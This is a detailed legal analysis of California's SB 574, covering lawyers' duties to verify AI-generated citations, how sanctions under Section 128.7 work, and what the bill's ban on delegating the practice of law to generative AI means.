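Documented cases declined during 2026. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which would end at about 200 at that pace. Some of the drop may disappear as late reports come in, and the database dates each case by the court's decision, which can come months after the filing. But AI use grew over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The drop in documented cases despite greater use suggests that obvious fakes have become rarer per brief.

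Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He told Robert that, all things considered, he did not think there were "that many cases". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing" and becoming a widespread nuisance for courts. She spoke while the count was still climbing steeply, so the newer figures support Charlotin's view. Still, even rare fakes can waste a court's time. The *Noland* court spent what it called excessive time looking for cases that did not exist and then researching the law without the help of the appellant's brief.

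### How often the tools are wrong

Tests of AI tools can count errors that would otherwise go uncaught, because the testers know the right answers. But these tests do not measure how often errors reach a judge, since a careful lawyer removes them first.

Stanford researchers ran the best-known test of legal research products in 2024. The systems they tested look up real documents before answering, but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The test showed that looking up documents does not eliminate hallucinations. But the products have changed since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lawyer should expect in 2027.

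The court in *Noland* cited a more alarming figure to support its concern that hallucinations were getting worse. A May 2025 Forbes article had reported that OpenAI's newest models hallucinated "30-50% of the time" in the company's own tests. Those were tests of general models, and the figure does not mean that up to half the citations in an AI-written brief would be false. The decline in documented cases during 2026 also makes the court's prediction look too pessimistic.

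More recent testing has looked at errors that are harder to detect. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, had models write briefs using real case law and federal court records. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Checking that every citation exists would catch none of these mistakes. A lawyer would need a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case, to find decisions that are no longer good law, and would need to know the client's case to recognize a needless concession.

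The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on older evidence when it explained the problem to legislators in July 2026. Its example of a language model was GPT-4, which came out in 2023. It used a newspaper quotation from March 2023 to explain why models get facts wrong, and GPT-4's bar exam result to illustrate their legal ability. The basic explanation of how a model predicts text still holds, and so does the advice to check its work. But the evidence does not show that a brief like Noland's was typical of what AI produced in 2026, and legislators who read the analysis could easily have concluded that it was.

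## Verifying citations and other AI output

SB 574 makes lawyers check for false output under two sections. Section 6068.1 requires an attorney who uses generative AI to take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct errors. Section 128.7 bars any citation in a court paper that an attorney responsible for the paper "has not personally verified", whatever its source. The two may differ in scope, as ComplexDiscovery pointed out in August, and a lawyer can comply with one while breaching the other. The table compares them using the enacted text on GovBuddy.

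| | Section 6068.1 | Section 128.7 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An attorney uses generative AI to assist in practicing law | An attorney files a paper in court, with or without AI |
| What it covers | All AI output, including summaries, letters and contracts | Citations |
| Who must check | Anyone, if the attorney's steps are reasonable overall | An attorney responsible for submitting the paper |
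| Standard | Reasonable steps | Personal verification, with no stated exception for reasonable mistakes |
| Main enforcement | State Bar discipline | Court sanctions |

### Reasonable steps

The bill does not define "reasonable steps". The phrase comes from Standard 10.80 and presumably means what a careful lawyer would do, given the purpose of the output and the harm an error could cause. A lawyer need not check anything when a chatbot suggests titles for a talk, but one who uses it to work out whether a client can still sue should look up the time limit and recalculate the dates.

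The wording is stricter for citations. The steps must address the accuracy of "all case and statutory citations", so checking a sample is not enough, even in an internal memo. Sampling may be enough for other output. Suppose AI summarizes 5,000 emails, and a lawyer compares 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals and finds no errors. The lawyer can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the summaries are wrong, which could still mean 50 wrong summaries. That error rate is probably acceptable for deciding which emails to read first, but not for assuring a court that no email mentions a certain payment.

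The duty to verify covers all "outputs", while the duty to correct covers only material the attorney uses. Read literally, the duty to verify applies even to a draft the lawyer discards, though it is hard to think of a reasonable step to take in that case. The duty to correct has no deadline, so it seems to apply if a lawyer learns in March that an AI summary filed in January was wrong, even if nobody else has noticed.

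The Senate's version also covered AI material that others prepared for the attorney, but the final text dropped those words. If a freelance researcher uses AI without telling the lawyer, the lawyer has arguably not used it, so Section 6068.1 might not apply. Section 128.7 would still apply to any citation from the research that ended up in a brief.

### What counts as verifying a citation

Neither section defines "verify". For a court decision, it could involve up to four checks:

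- The decision exists, and the reference leads to it.
- Any words the brief quotes appear in it.
- It supports the point for which the brief cites it.
- It is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has displaced it.

A court will probably require a lawyer to check at least that a cited case exists, that any quotations from it are accurate, and that it supports the sentence it is cited for. On the narrowest reading, the lawyer would only have to confirm that the case exists. That check would have missed the main faults in *Noland*, where the rule originated, because nearly all the cases in the brief were real but many of the quotations and descriptions were wrong or invented. A lawyer who cites a case is also telling the judge that it supports the sentence, so it makes little sense to call the citation verified when nobody has checked that it does.

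It is less certain whether the rule also requires a check that the case is still good law, since a citation to an overruled case can accurately state what the case held. This may not matter much, because a lawyer who relies on an overruled case without making a reasonable inquiry will usually breach the older certification that existing law supports the legal contentions.

The bill also leaves unclear whether an honest mistake breaches the rule. "Verify" can mean to carry out a check or to confirm that something is true. An attorney who compares a quotation with the opinion but misses one wrong word has verified the quotation in the first sense but not the second. Section 6068.1 supports the stricter second meaning, because it requires "reasonable steps to" verify, and the bill leaves those words out of Section 128.7. But the word "personally" suggests that the rule is mainly about who does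 the checking. Citing a nonexistent case would probably breach the rule under either meaning, because an attorney who looked for the case would not have found it.

California lawyers also use "verified" for a pleading that a party swears is true, and the opening subdivision of Section 128.7 uses the word that way. The new rule almost certainly does not require an oath, and it does not require a certificate listing the checks.

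Running a brief through a second AI system, as Noland's lawyer did, is probably not personal verification, because the lawyer has read a program's report on the citation without looking at the source. That problem does not arise when a tool opens the decision and the lawyer looks at it. Under Section 6068.1, however, an automated check could be one of several reasonable steps.

Section 128.7 covers "any citations", which is broader than the "case and statutory citations" in Section 6068.1. It probably includes regulations, treatises and articles, and it may include references to evidence, such as a page of a deposition transcript. The section also applies to "any other paper filed in any court", which would include an expert's written declaration. In the federal case *Concord v. Anthropic*, an expert's declaration cited a real article under a false title. If a similar declaration were filed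 in a California court, an attorney would have to verify the expert's references, and a scientific declaration can have hundreds.

### Who must check, and how much they must read

The August amendments removed "read and" from the citation rule and changed "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible". In September, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel printed both versions and described the amendment as slight (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026), but both changes could make a real difference to how firms divide the work.

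Deleting "read" matters most when a brief cites an 80-page opinion for a single sentence. Under the Senate's text, the lawyer might have had to read the whole opinion. Now the lawyer should need to read only enough to confirm the quotation and the point it is cited for. That still means reading the passage and some of the surrounding text, because the sentence may come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of a losing argument. In *Guerra Quezada*, the lawyer attributed a line from a dissent to the majority. The deletion also leaves in place the duty to read described in *Noland*.

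"The attorney responsible" suggested one person, most naturally whoever signed the paper, while "an attorney responsible" allows for several. An associate (a junior lawyer) who drafted the brief and appears on it as counsel could be one of them. An associate who only checks citations in a brief under other lawyers' names is probably not responsible for submitting it. Paralegals and law students do not qualify because they are not attorneys.

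The new wording is ambiguous when two attorneys are responsible for a paper and only one has checked a citation. On one reading, the paper contains a citation that "an attorney responsible" has not verified, because the other attorney hasn't checked it. Every responsible attorney would then have to check every citation. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, since it would make the rule stricter through an amendment that also removed the requirement to read. The natural meaning is that at least one responsible attorney must have verified each citation, so two could presumably split the list between them.

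Opponents of letting associates do the checking could argue that the Legislature considered and rejected allowing supervised attorneys to do it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed as agreed a change that would have let a supervised attorney read the cases, but the text printed on 2 July left it out. However, that change never appeared in a printed version of the bill, so no one voted to remove it, and the change to "an attorney" six weeks later moved in a similar direction.

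ComplexDiscovery concluded that the rule still doesn't allow lawyers to delegate checking to junior staff because the Assembly kept "personally verified". That is right about paralegals, but it gives too little weight to the word "an" in the case of associates. A firm that wants to avoid the question of whether an associate's check is enough can have the associate who checked the citations sign the brief along with the partner. Section 128.7 requires the signature of "at least one" attorney of record, so both can sign.

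### How sanctions work

A lawyer who wants the court to sanction an opponent under Section 128.7 has to follow a set procedure:

1. The lawyer writes a motion, separate from any other, that describes the specific conduct, and serves it on the opponent without filing it.
2. The opponent has 21 days, or another period the court sets, to withdraw or correct the challenged paper.
3. If the opponent does neither, the lawyer may file the motion, and the opponent gets a reasonable chance to respond.
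4. The judge decides whether there was a violation and whether to sanction it, taking into account whether the party asking for sanctions exercised due diligence.
5. If the judge imposes a sanction, the order must describe the conduct and explain the reasons.

The judge may make the losing side pay the cost of the motion, so bringing a weak one is risky, but ignoring a sound one can also be expensive. The blog California Attorney's Fees describes a July 2025 appellate ruling in a case where parties undermined their own claims in depositions but corrected nothing after receiving the safe harbor papers. The other side asked for about $335,000, and the trial court awarded $105,000, though one group of attorneys later won on appeal. That dispute was about whole claims, and a single bad citation would normally cost far less.

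Withdrawing after the 21 days may be too late. In *Nu v. Nguyen* (2013), the plaintiff dropped her case the day before the hearing on the sanctions motion, and the California Court of Appeal still upheld the sanctions.

A judge can also start the process by ordering the lawyer to explain why the conduct was not a violation. The lawyer again has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. The equivalent federal rule, Rule 11, gives no such period when the judge acts without a motion. The judge can impose a monetary penalty only if the order was issued before the parties settled or voluntarily dismissed the claims involved, and the penalty goes to the court. Plaintiff Magazine's *Why can't we all be civil?* discusses a 2013 case, *Interstate Specialty Marketing v. ICRA Sapphire*, in which a trial judge acting without a motion ordered payment to the opposing side, which had not asked for it, although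 the text of Section 128.7 does not allow such a payment.

Whoever starts the process, the sanction must not exceed what is needed to deter the lawyer, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. If the other side spent $8,000 looking for an invented case, the judge may award all, part or none of it, depending on what deterrence requires, so the opponent may not be fully compensated. The judge can also choose a nonmonetary sanction, such as ordering the lawyer to file a corrected brief or take a course.

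Unless circumstances are exceptional, a law firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees. This rule appears in the paragraph on motions by a party, so it may not apply when the judge acts without a motion. Even then, the judge could sanction a firm that was itself responsible for the violation. A lawyer who wants to contest a sanction must appeal in their own name. California Attorney's Fees describes a 2010 case in which only the client appealed properly, so the court had no power to consider the attorney's challenge to a $10,000 award.

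The 21-day safe harbor does not fit the new rule well. A lawyer can fix a false citation by filing a corrected brief, but if the citation is accurate and no responsible attorney checked it, the brief contains nothing to correct. The sensible solution is for a responsible attorney to check the citation within the 21 days and tell the other side, although the text does not provide for that.

Timing can also be a problem. On an ordinary motion in a California trial court, the opposing brief is due only nine court days before the hearing, so the judge may rule before the 21-day safe harbor ends. The other side can still point out a false citation at the hearing, because the safe harbor delays only the request for sanctions.

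### An example with 30 citations

Suppose a partner signs and files a brief with 30 citations on Monday, 1 February 2027, for a hearing on 30 April. An associate checked the citations the previous Friday and told the partner they were all fine. The partner did not look up any of them, and one of the cases does not exist.

If the partner is the only attorney responsible for submitting the brief, all 30 citations breach Section 128.7, including the 29 accurate ones. If the associate is also responsible, for example because both signed, the 29 accurate citations comply. The invented citation is a breach either way. The associate may have confirmed that the volume and page led to a case without noticing that it wasn't the one cited.

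Section 6068.1 applies only if someone used AI. If AI supplied the invented case, the partner could argue under that section that having another lawyer check every citation was a reasonable step. That argument might succeed, but it would be no defense under Section 128.7.

The other side discovers the false citation and acts a week after the filing:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The firm files the brief |
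| 8 February | The other side hands the firm an unfiled motion for sanctions |
| 1 March | The 21 days end; if the firm has corrected the brief by now, the motion cannot go forward |
| 2 March | If the firm has not corrected the brief, the other side may file the motion |
| 30 April | The judge hears the motion that the brief supports, and could hear the sanctions motion the same day |

If the judge had noticed the citation first and served an order on 10 February, the firm would have had until 3 March to correct the brief. If the case had settled on 20 February, before any such order, the judge could not have imposed a monetary sanction without a motion from the other side.

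If the firm does nothing until the hearing and then apologizes, the judge could make the partner and the firm pay some of the other side's fees, and the associate too if he or she was responsible for the violation. The apology would count in their favor, since people who admit a mistake usually need less deterring, but it would have helped much more before 1 March. Correcting the brief in time would end the matter under Section 128.7, but it would not prevent State Bar discipline or limit the court's other powers.

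Without the invented case, nobody outside the firm would have learned that the partner checked nothing. Lawyers check citations in private, and the other side normally has no right to see a firm's internal notes, so in practice the rule will mostly add a violation in cases where a citation turns out to be false. The law does not require a firm to record who checked each citation and when, but a firm that does will find it easier to answer an accusation.

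### Papers and people outside the rule

Section 128.7 does not apply to "disclosures and discovery requests, responses, objections, and motions". The exclusion for motions matters most, because a brief asking a judge to make the other side hand over documents may cite a dozen cases. The new paragraph refers to "any other paper filed in any court", but the exclusion covers the whole section, so those citations appear to fall outside the rule. Section 6068.1 still requires a lawyer who used AI to write the brief to take reasonable steps to verify it. But if the lawyer copied a false citation from an old memo, neither new duty applies, and the judge would have to rely on older powers.

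Briefs to arbitrators are also outside the rule, because an arbitrator is not a court. The same issue arose under the older parts of Section 128.7 in *Optimal Markets v. Salant, No. H038571 (D6 Nov. 26, 2013)*. After an arbitrator declined to sanction one side's attorneys, the winning side asked a trial court to sanction them under Section 128.7, and the trial court refused. The appeals court began from the premise that the section depends on a lawyer having signed a pleading.

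The new rule does not seem to apply to people who represent themselves, since it refers only to "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading". Courts are unlikely to adopt an extremely literal reading, under which these people might be unable to cite anything because no attorney has verified their citations. They remain subject to the older certification, so they can still face sanctions if they base an argument on invented cases without making a reasonable inquiry.

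The bill's citation checks don't apply to people without lawyers, who account for most of the documented cases of false citations. There is a fair reason to exempt them, since they may not have access to a legal database or know how to tell whether a case is still good law, and a strict rule could punish them for being unable to afford a lawyer. But their fake citations waste as much of a judge's time as an attorney's do. The Legislature could have required everyone to confirm that a cited case exists, which takes no legal training, and left the other checks to attorneys.

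This gap may also cover some lawyers. California allows a lawyer to draft papers that a client then files alone. That lawyer has not submitted the papers and may not count as responsible for submitting them, but Section 6068.1 would still apply if the lawyer used AI.

The ban on unverified citations probably applies to appellate briefs, since "any court" includes appellate courts, but it is less clear how an appellate court would enforce it. Rule 8.276, in California Courts' *California Rules of Court 2024* (2024), lists the grounds on which a Court of Appeal may impose sanctions: frivolous appeals or appeals taken solely for delay, irrelevant material in the record, frivolous motions, and other unreasonable violations of the appellate rules. The list does not include a breach of Section 128.7. A brief with invented cases would usually fall under one of the listed grounds, as in *Noland*,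 but a brief with an accurate citation that no responsible attorney checked might not.

On appeal, the court must give written notice that it is considering sanctions, and the lawyer then has 10 days to file an opposition. There is no 21-day safe harbor. A party that wants sanctions must file its motion no later than 10 days after the appellant's reply brief is due, with a sworn statement supporting the amount it seeks.

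A court could apply Section 128.7 directly instead. The law firm Duane Morris describes an earlier appeal about whether a Court of Appeal could sanction someone for a frivolous motion. The court noted that Section 128.5, a related sanctions statute, applied to trial courts and did not mention appellate courts, but it still considered whether the statute's purposes applied on appeal too. Section 128.7 refers simply to "the court", which makes it somewhat easier to argue that it applies on appeal. A lawyer filing an appellate brief should verify the citations as the rule requires and not count on having 21 days to fix them.

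### The misplaced protection for clients

Section 128.7 has long protected clients from paying for their lawyers' bad legal arguments. A court could not impose a monetary sanction on a party with a lawyer for a violation of "paragraph (2) of subdivision (b)", which was the rule on legal contentions. The protection made sense because most clients can't judge whether a legal argument is frivolous.

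SB 574 renumbered the subdivision but did not change the sentence that protects clients from monetary sanctions for violations of paragraph (2). That paragraph used to contain the rule on legal contentions, which is now in subparagraph (B) of paragraph (1), and it now contains the new rule on citations. As ComplexDiscovery noted before the bill passed, this means clients are protected from monetary sanctions for unverified citations but no longer for unwarranted legal arguments.

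California Attorney's Fees describes *Nagy*, an unpublished 2008 decision on an environmental dispute. The winning side followed the sanctions procedure correctly but lost a $6,554 award on appeal because the award was against the clients instead of their attorneys. If the legal arguments were the problem in a similar case after 1 January 2027, the winning side could argue that the clients are no longer protected from such an award.

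Clients would not become liable automatically. A court can sanction only those who violated the section or are responsible for the violation, and a client who left the legal arguments to a lawyer has a good defense. In the 2010 case about the $10,000 award, the court declined to hold a represented party liable for a violation it was not responsible for. The clients most at risk are those who insisted on an argument after their lawyer warned against it, and companies whose in-house lawyers helped write the argument.

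The change looks like a drafting mistake. The official digest of the bill does not mention it, and no committee explained why clients should lose the old protection. Courts sometimes correct obvious errors like this. But on 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee listed among the bill's provisions the ban on monetary sanctions against represented parties for unverified citations. A lawyer seeking sanctions could cite that listing as evidence that legislators knew what the reference would do. The listing shows only that the committee noticed the new protection, not that anyone meant to remove the old one. The Legislature could fix the problem by making the sentence refer to both rules.

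### The cost of personal checking

The most developed objection to the citation rule is that it makes legal work more expensive. Farella Braun + Martel pointed out in *California’s SB 574*, published in May, that junior attorneys and paralegals can check citations at lower rates. The bill, as it then stood, would have required the attorney responsible for the filing to read and verify every source personally. The firm saw "no room" to delegate the work. It also objected that a lawyer who didn't check personally would break the rule even if every citation was accurate.

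The extra cost depends on who counts as a responsible attorney. Suppose each of the 30 citations in the example takes ten minutes to check, or five hours in all. If the associate bills $400 an hour and the partner $800, the client pays $2,000 for the associate to do the work or $4,000 for the partner. If the associate can be a responsible attorney, the rule adds nothing to the client's bill. The change from "the" to "an" weakens the objection considerably, though it does not help a firm that uses paralegals to check citations. Lawyers who practice alone and already check their own citations will see no difference.

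The main reply to complaints about the cost of checking comes from *Noland*, where the court treated reading one's authorities as an existing duty. Lawyers therefore already owed some of this work. When a lawyer does not do it, the court and the opponent's client bear the cost. It is fairer, and usually cheaper, for the person who chose the citation to check it.

That is a good reason to require someone at the firm to check, but a weaker reason to require a responsible attorney to do it, since a careful paralegal's check of a quotation protects the court just as well. Noland's lawyer relied on AI tools, not junior staff, so the case offers no evidence that checks by paralegals are inadequate. The better argument for involving the attorney is that deciding whether a cited case supports the point requires legal judgment, and the person who knows the argument is best placed to make that decision.

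Firms can keep the cost down by dividing the work. A paralegal can find each case, confirm the reference and mark the quoted passage, leaving the attorney to compare the passage with the brief and decide whether it supports the point. If the attorney's part takes three minutes a citation, the partner in the example would spend 90 minutes instead of five hours. The attorney would still look at every source, which is probably enough now that the rule no longer requires reading each case in full.

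## Delegating the practice of law to AI

The rules on citations imply that a lawyer may have AI write a brief if an attorney checks the citations. But Section 6068.1 also includes this sentence: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." Read strictly, it might forbid having AI write the brief at all.

The bill does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law". On a broad reading, a lawyer breaks the rule by asking a chatbot for the first draft of a contract, even if the lawyer then revises it carefully. A narrow reading prohibits only letting AI's legal work take effect without the lawyer exercising any judgment. The rest of the bill supports the narrow reading, and a court would probably adopt it, but no court can apply the rule until it takes effect in January 2027.

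The Senate passed the bill in January without the ban on delegation by attorneys. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the ban through amendments in July but did not explain it. In its analysis, the committee listed the agreed amendments without mentioning the ban, then noted that Umberg had accepted other "clarifying and conforming changes".

### Delegation, assistance and supervision

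A person who delegates a task may stay closely involved in it or not at all. A partner who delegates a memo to an associate normally reads it before relying on it. Farella Braun + Martel used "delegate" in this sense when it complained that the bill left no room to delegate citation checks to junior staff. But a company's board that delegates a decision to a committee may never look at the question again.

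The narrow reading takes the word in the board's sense and separates three things:

- AI assists a lawyer when it produces material, such as a summary or a draft, that the lawyer uses in reaching their own judgment.
- A lawyer supervises AI by setting its task, checking the result, and changing or rejecting it where necessary.
- A lawyer delegates the practice of law when AI makes a legal judgment and the lawyer lets it take effect without making that judgment too.

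On the broad reading, supervision makes no difference, because the lawyer has delegated the work as soon as AI does it.

### What California courts call the practice of law

Since 1927, the State Bar Act has allowed only active members of the State Bar to practice law in California. Breaking that rule is a misdemeanor. The act does not define the practice of law, so courts have used a definition from *People v. Merchants Protective Corp.* (1922), a case about a corporation accused of practicing law. The definition covers work in court proceedings, as well as legal advice and the preparation of contracts and other legal documents even when there is no lawsuit.

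That definition is hard to apply. *Baron v. City of Los Angeles* (1970) involved a lawyer who often appeared before city bodies and objected to registering as a lobbyist. The California Supreme Court wrote in that case that deciding whether a particular activity fell within the definition could be "a formidable endeavor".

The same court returned to the definition in *Birbrower, Montalbano, Condon & Frank v. Superior Court* (1998), a dispute over a New York law firm's fee. The firm had no lawyers licensed in California, but it represented a California company in a dispute over a software contract. Its lawyers flew in, advised the client on strategy and demanded $15 million from the other side. The dispute settled before arbitration, so none of them appeared in a courtroom or at a hearing. Justice Chin, writing for the majority, still held that the firm had practiced law in California without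 a license and could not enforce its fee agreement, worth more than $1 million, for the work it did there.

Justice Kennard dissented, calling the majority's definition "overbroad". She would have limited the practice of law to representing others in judicial proceedings and to work that requires a trained legal mind. Much routine drafting would fall outside that test, so a lawyer could delegate it to AI even under the broad reading of SB 574. But she was the only dissenter, and the majority's definition is binding.

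The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered bankruptcy software in *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (Fletcher, 2007). Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website whose owner was not a lawyer, and typed his debts, income and property into a series of boxes. The program then produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms. It also chose which exemptions he would claim, meaning the property that creditors could not take, and supplied the section number of the California statute.

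The court applied California law and distinguished clerical help from personal guidance. Typing a customer's answers into a form is clerical, and a printed manual with general instructions may also be acceptable. This program determined where to put each answer and which exemptions to claim, and the website advertised it as an "expert system" that knew the law. The court held that the business had engaged in the unauthorized practice of law, but declined in a footnote to say whether "software alone" could do so.

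SB 574 does not answer that question either. If only people can practice law, nobody can delegate it to a program, and the ban would forbid something impossible. A court would more sensibly read the ban to cover work that would be the practice of law if a person did it. *Reynoso* helps identify that work, although a federal court's view of California law does not bind California courts.

In both *Birbrower* and *Reynoso*, the unlicensed person dealt with the client without a California lawyer as intermediary. A short bankruptcy order, *Jennifer Anne Newman* (2007), suggests that a lawyer's supervision can affect whether such work counts as unauthorized practice. A document preparer named Hall collected a debtor's information on a worksheet that a lawyer had written. The judge called this unauthorized practice because the lawyer neither supervised Hall nor represented the debtor. That reasoning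 would not have applied if the debtor's own lawyer had supervised the work.

### Fraser's argument

The fullest case for the broad reading comes from Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer who belongs to a group of lawyers enthusiastic about AI. Fraser, in *California SB 574*, published on 26 August 2026, accepted most of the bill but warned that this one sentence could threaten the sale and use of legal AI in the state. The sentence did not change before the Governor signed the bill, so his argument applies to the law as enacted. It runs as follows:

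1. The practice of law includes giving legal advice and drafting legal documents.
2. The bill forbids delegating the practice of law and makes no exception for supervised work.
3. A lawyer who has AI write a draft has delegated the drafting.
4. Ordinary AI drafting may therefore be unlawful, even if a lawyer reviews every word.

Fraser defends the first two premises and leaves the third unstated. He asks what "delegate" means, but devotes most of the essay to "the practice of law".

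The first premise is correct under *Merchants* and *Birbrower*. Fraser then casts doubt on the boundary by imagining a solo lawyer with a few staff. Nobody objects when her assistant takes down new clients' details or her paralegal writes first drafts, so perhaps not all client contact or drafting is the practice of law. A simpler explanation is that the lawyer is the one practicing law, because she reviews the paralegal's draft and gives it to the client as her own work. The same explanation fits a draft written by AI.

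He then replaces "the practice of law" in the statute with particular tasks, such as drafting advice or finding the right form, and concludes that the statute bans delegating each of them. He calls this the transitive property of equality, but drafting is only part of the practice of law, so the two are not equal. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because a person without a license can be practicing law by drafting a single contract for someone else.

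His second premise is accurate too. The sentence contains no words such as "without supervision", and the Legislature could easily have added them. One reason to omit them is that a lawyer who signs off on whatever a program produces might claim to be supervising it. But the omission leaves careful lawyers unsure whether ordinary drafting is safe.

The argument fails at its unstated third premise. In the enacted text on GovBuddy, the duties to verify citations, correct hallucinations and disclose AI use immediately follow the ban, and they apply to an attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law". Section 128.7 likewise refers to citations "provided by generative artificial intelligence". These rules make sense only if lawyers may use AI for research and writing. If asking AI for a draft were already illegal delegation, many of the duties would apply mainly to lawyers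 who had already broken the law.

Fraser might answer that "assist" covers only clerical help, the only work he thinks the ban leaves to AI. But a program that formats a document or sorts a list of witnesses does not produce case citations for a lawyer to verify. A more modest version of his argument would allow AI research and forbid AI drafting. The text does not distinguish between the two, and a lawyer who used AI only for research would rarely need a rule about hallucinations in the material they use.

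SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making process to generative AI. The Legislature left those words out of the ban on attorneys delegating the practice of law, which suggests that an attorney may give AI some parts of the work.

The bill's history supports this reading. Until July, the text placed duties on an attorney who "uses generative artificial intelligence to practice law", according to the successive digests on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. The July amendments changed that phrase to "to assist in the practice of law" and added the ban on delegating. The two changes seem related. The old wording implied that a lawyer could use AI to practice law, while the amended text distinguishes between using AI for help, which the bill regulates, and delegating to it, which the bill forbids.

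### What officials and lawyers have said the ban means

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), a press release the Governor of California issued on the day of signing, described SB 574 as barring lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI. The word "fully" favors the narrow reading, but the press release also supports Fraser's first premise, because it gives drafting briefs as an example of core legal work. It does not settle whether a lawyer who has AI write a whole brief and then reviews it has "fully" handed over the drafting.

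In an alert that Carolino quotes, the large law firm Holland & Knight said "a reasonable interpretation" is that AI can help with research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence, while attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment behind the work. This is sensible advice, but lawyers must also actually exercise that judgment. A lawyer is responsible for a contract even if nobody at the firm read it, so a rule that required only responsibility wouldn't forbid anything.

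How far a court would rely on such statements depends first on whether the text is clear. As Chin explained in *Birbrower*, courts give a statute's words their ordinary meaning and do not look further if that meaning is clear. A judge who found the ban clear when read with the next paragraph would therefore not need to consider a press release. If the ban still seemed ambiguous, the judge would turn to the legislative history, and would normally give more weight to a committee's report, which all members could read, than to one person's remarks.

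The committee analysis is therefore the most useful of these sources, although it does not discuss the sentence. According to the analysis, hallucination makes generative AI "unsuited to practice law unsupervised", but tools used correctly can speed up legal work. Both remarks fit a ban on unsupervised work better than a ban on AI drafting. ComplexDiscovery reported that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the 1 July hearing that lawyers she had spoken with treat AI output as a first draft they must review. She did not suggest that this would become illegal.

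Umberg told Reuters after the January vote that the state needed to ensure that "real people, not algorithms, are making legal decisions". His statement summarizes the narrow reading well, but he made it months before the ban existed. The Governor's description carries little weight because his office wrote it after the Legislature had finished. Holland & Knight's description has no official standing, so a judge would follow it only if its reasoning were convincing.

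### The State Bar's standard for agents

AI agents make the difference between assistance and delegation more important. A chatbot answers one question at a time, while an agent can pursue a goal through several steps, choosing tools and carrying out tasks without a person approving each step. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples from legal work: revising a pleading several times, preparing discovery responses, coordinating document review, and handling client intake.

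The guidance forbids lawyers to let an agent do any of the following without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review":

- make substantive legal determinations;
- communicate legal advice;
- prepare and file pleadings;
- otherwise act as a client's representative.

It sets stricter rules for dealing with courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let AI file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make statements to it on the lawyer's behalf. The lawyer must arrange more oversight for systems that can act more independently. Because vendors update their products, the lawyer must also reassess a system periodically, including before giving it a new kind of legal task.

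Under this standard, the lawyer must keep control of strategy, such as which claims to bring and which arguments to make, in addition to checking for hallucinations. A lawyer can gradually lose that control if an AI agent decides which issues to work on first and the lawyer only approves the results.

The State Bar's board approved the guidance in May, seven weeks before the ban on delegation appeared in the bill. The guidance therefore does not interpret the ban, but it does show how the regulator uses the word "delegate". It states that a lawyer's professional judgment "cannot be delegated to AI", yet it allows lawyers to use AI for drafting and to charge for the time they spend editing the results. Fraser could point out that SB 574 refers to the practice of law, which is broader than professional judgment. Even so, the guidance is the best available working standard, and a lawyer who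 follows it should comply with the ban if the ban is read narrowly.

### Five uses of AI

The two readings agree on some uses and disagree sharply on others.

| Use of AI | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intake chatbot | Lawful only for clerical questions and appointments | Lawful unless it gives callers legal advice or decides legal questions about their cases |
| First draft reviewed by a lawyer | Unlawful | Lawful if the lawyer really reviews it |
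| AI document review in discovery | Probably unlawful where it requires legal judgment | Lawful if lawyers set the criteria, test the results and decide the difficult cases |
| Contract sent without review | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Agent that files papers | Unlawful if it also wrote them | Unlawful unless a lawyer has approved each paper |

A law firm's intake chatbot does clerical work when it asks callers for their name, the other side's name and the date of an accident, then books a meeting. If it tells a caller that the deadline to sue has passed, it has applied the law to one person's facts, much as the program in *Reynoso* did, and the caller may give up a valid claim without ever reaching a lawyer. A firm can turn people away for business reasons, such as not handling a type of case, but a lawyer should make any refusal that depends on the strength of the claim.

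**A first draft that a lawyer reviews.** This is the most common of the five uses, and the one where the choice of reading matters most. On the narrow reading, whether the lawyer has delegated anything depends on the quality of the review. A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief, satisfy Section 128.7, and still break the ban by never considering whether the brief makes the right arguments. Deciding on the main arguments before asking for the draft helps, because a fluent draft can make the arguments it contains look like the only ones available.

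**AI document review in discovery.** A company that has to hand over evidence might have AI sort 200,000 emails by relevance and set aside those that are privileged, such as confidential messages to its lawyers. ComplexDiscovery observed that the bill does not say whether this counts as delegation. Lawyers use the software because they cannot read every email, so the guidance's instruction to review and approve "all outputs" is hard to follow literally. A workable approach is for lawyers to write the criteria, read a random sample, correct the instructions and test again. Privilege needs closer review because it often depends on why someone wrote a message, and a mistake can expose a client's secrets. ComplexDiscovery recommends recording the lawyer's judgment at each decision point.

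Older review software, which only ranks documents by likely relevance, is not generative AI. A lawyer who relied on it without checking might breach the duty of competence but would not break this rule, although the risk to the client could be the same.

If AI drafts a lease for a client and the firm sends it unread, the firm's lawyer has delegated the practice of law under either reading, even if the lease is flawless. A lawyer can avoid this by approving the clauses in advance and having AI fill in only names and dates. But if the AI chooses which clauses suit the client, it is making the kind of selection that the court in *Reynoso* treated as legal judgment.

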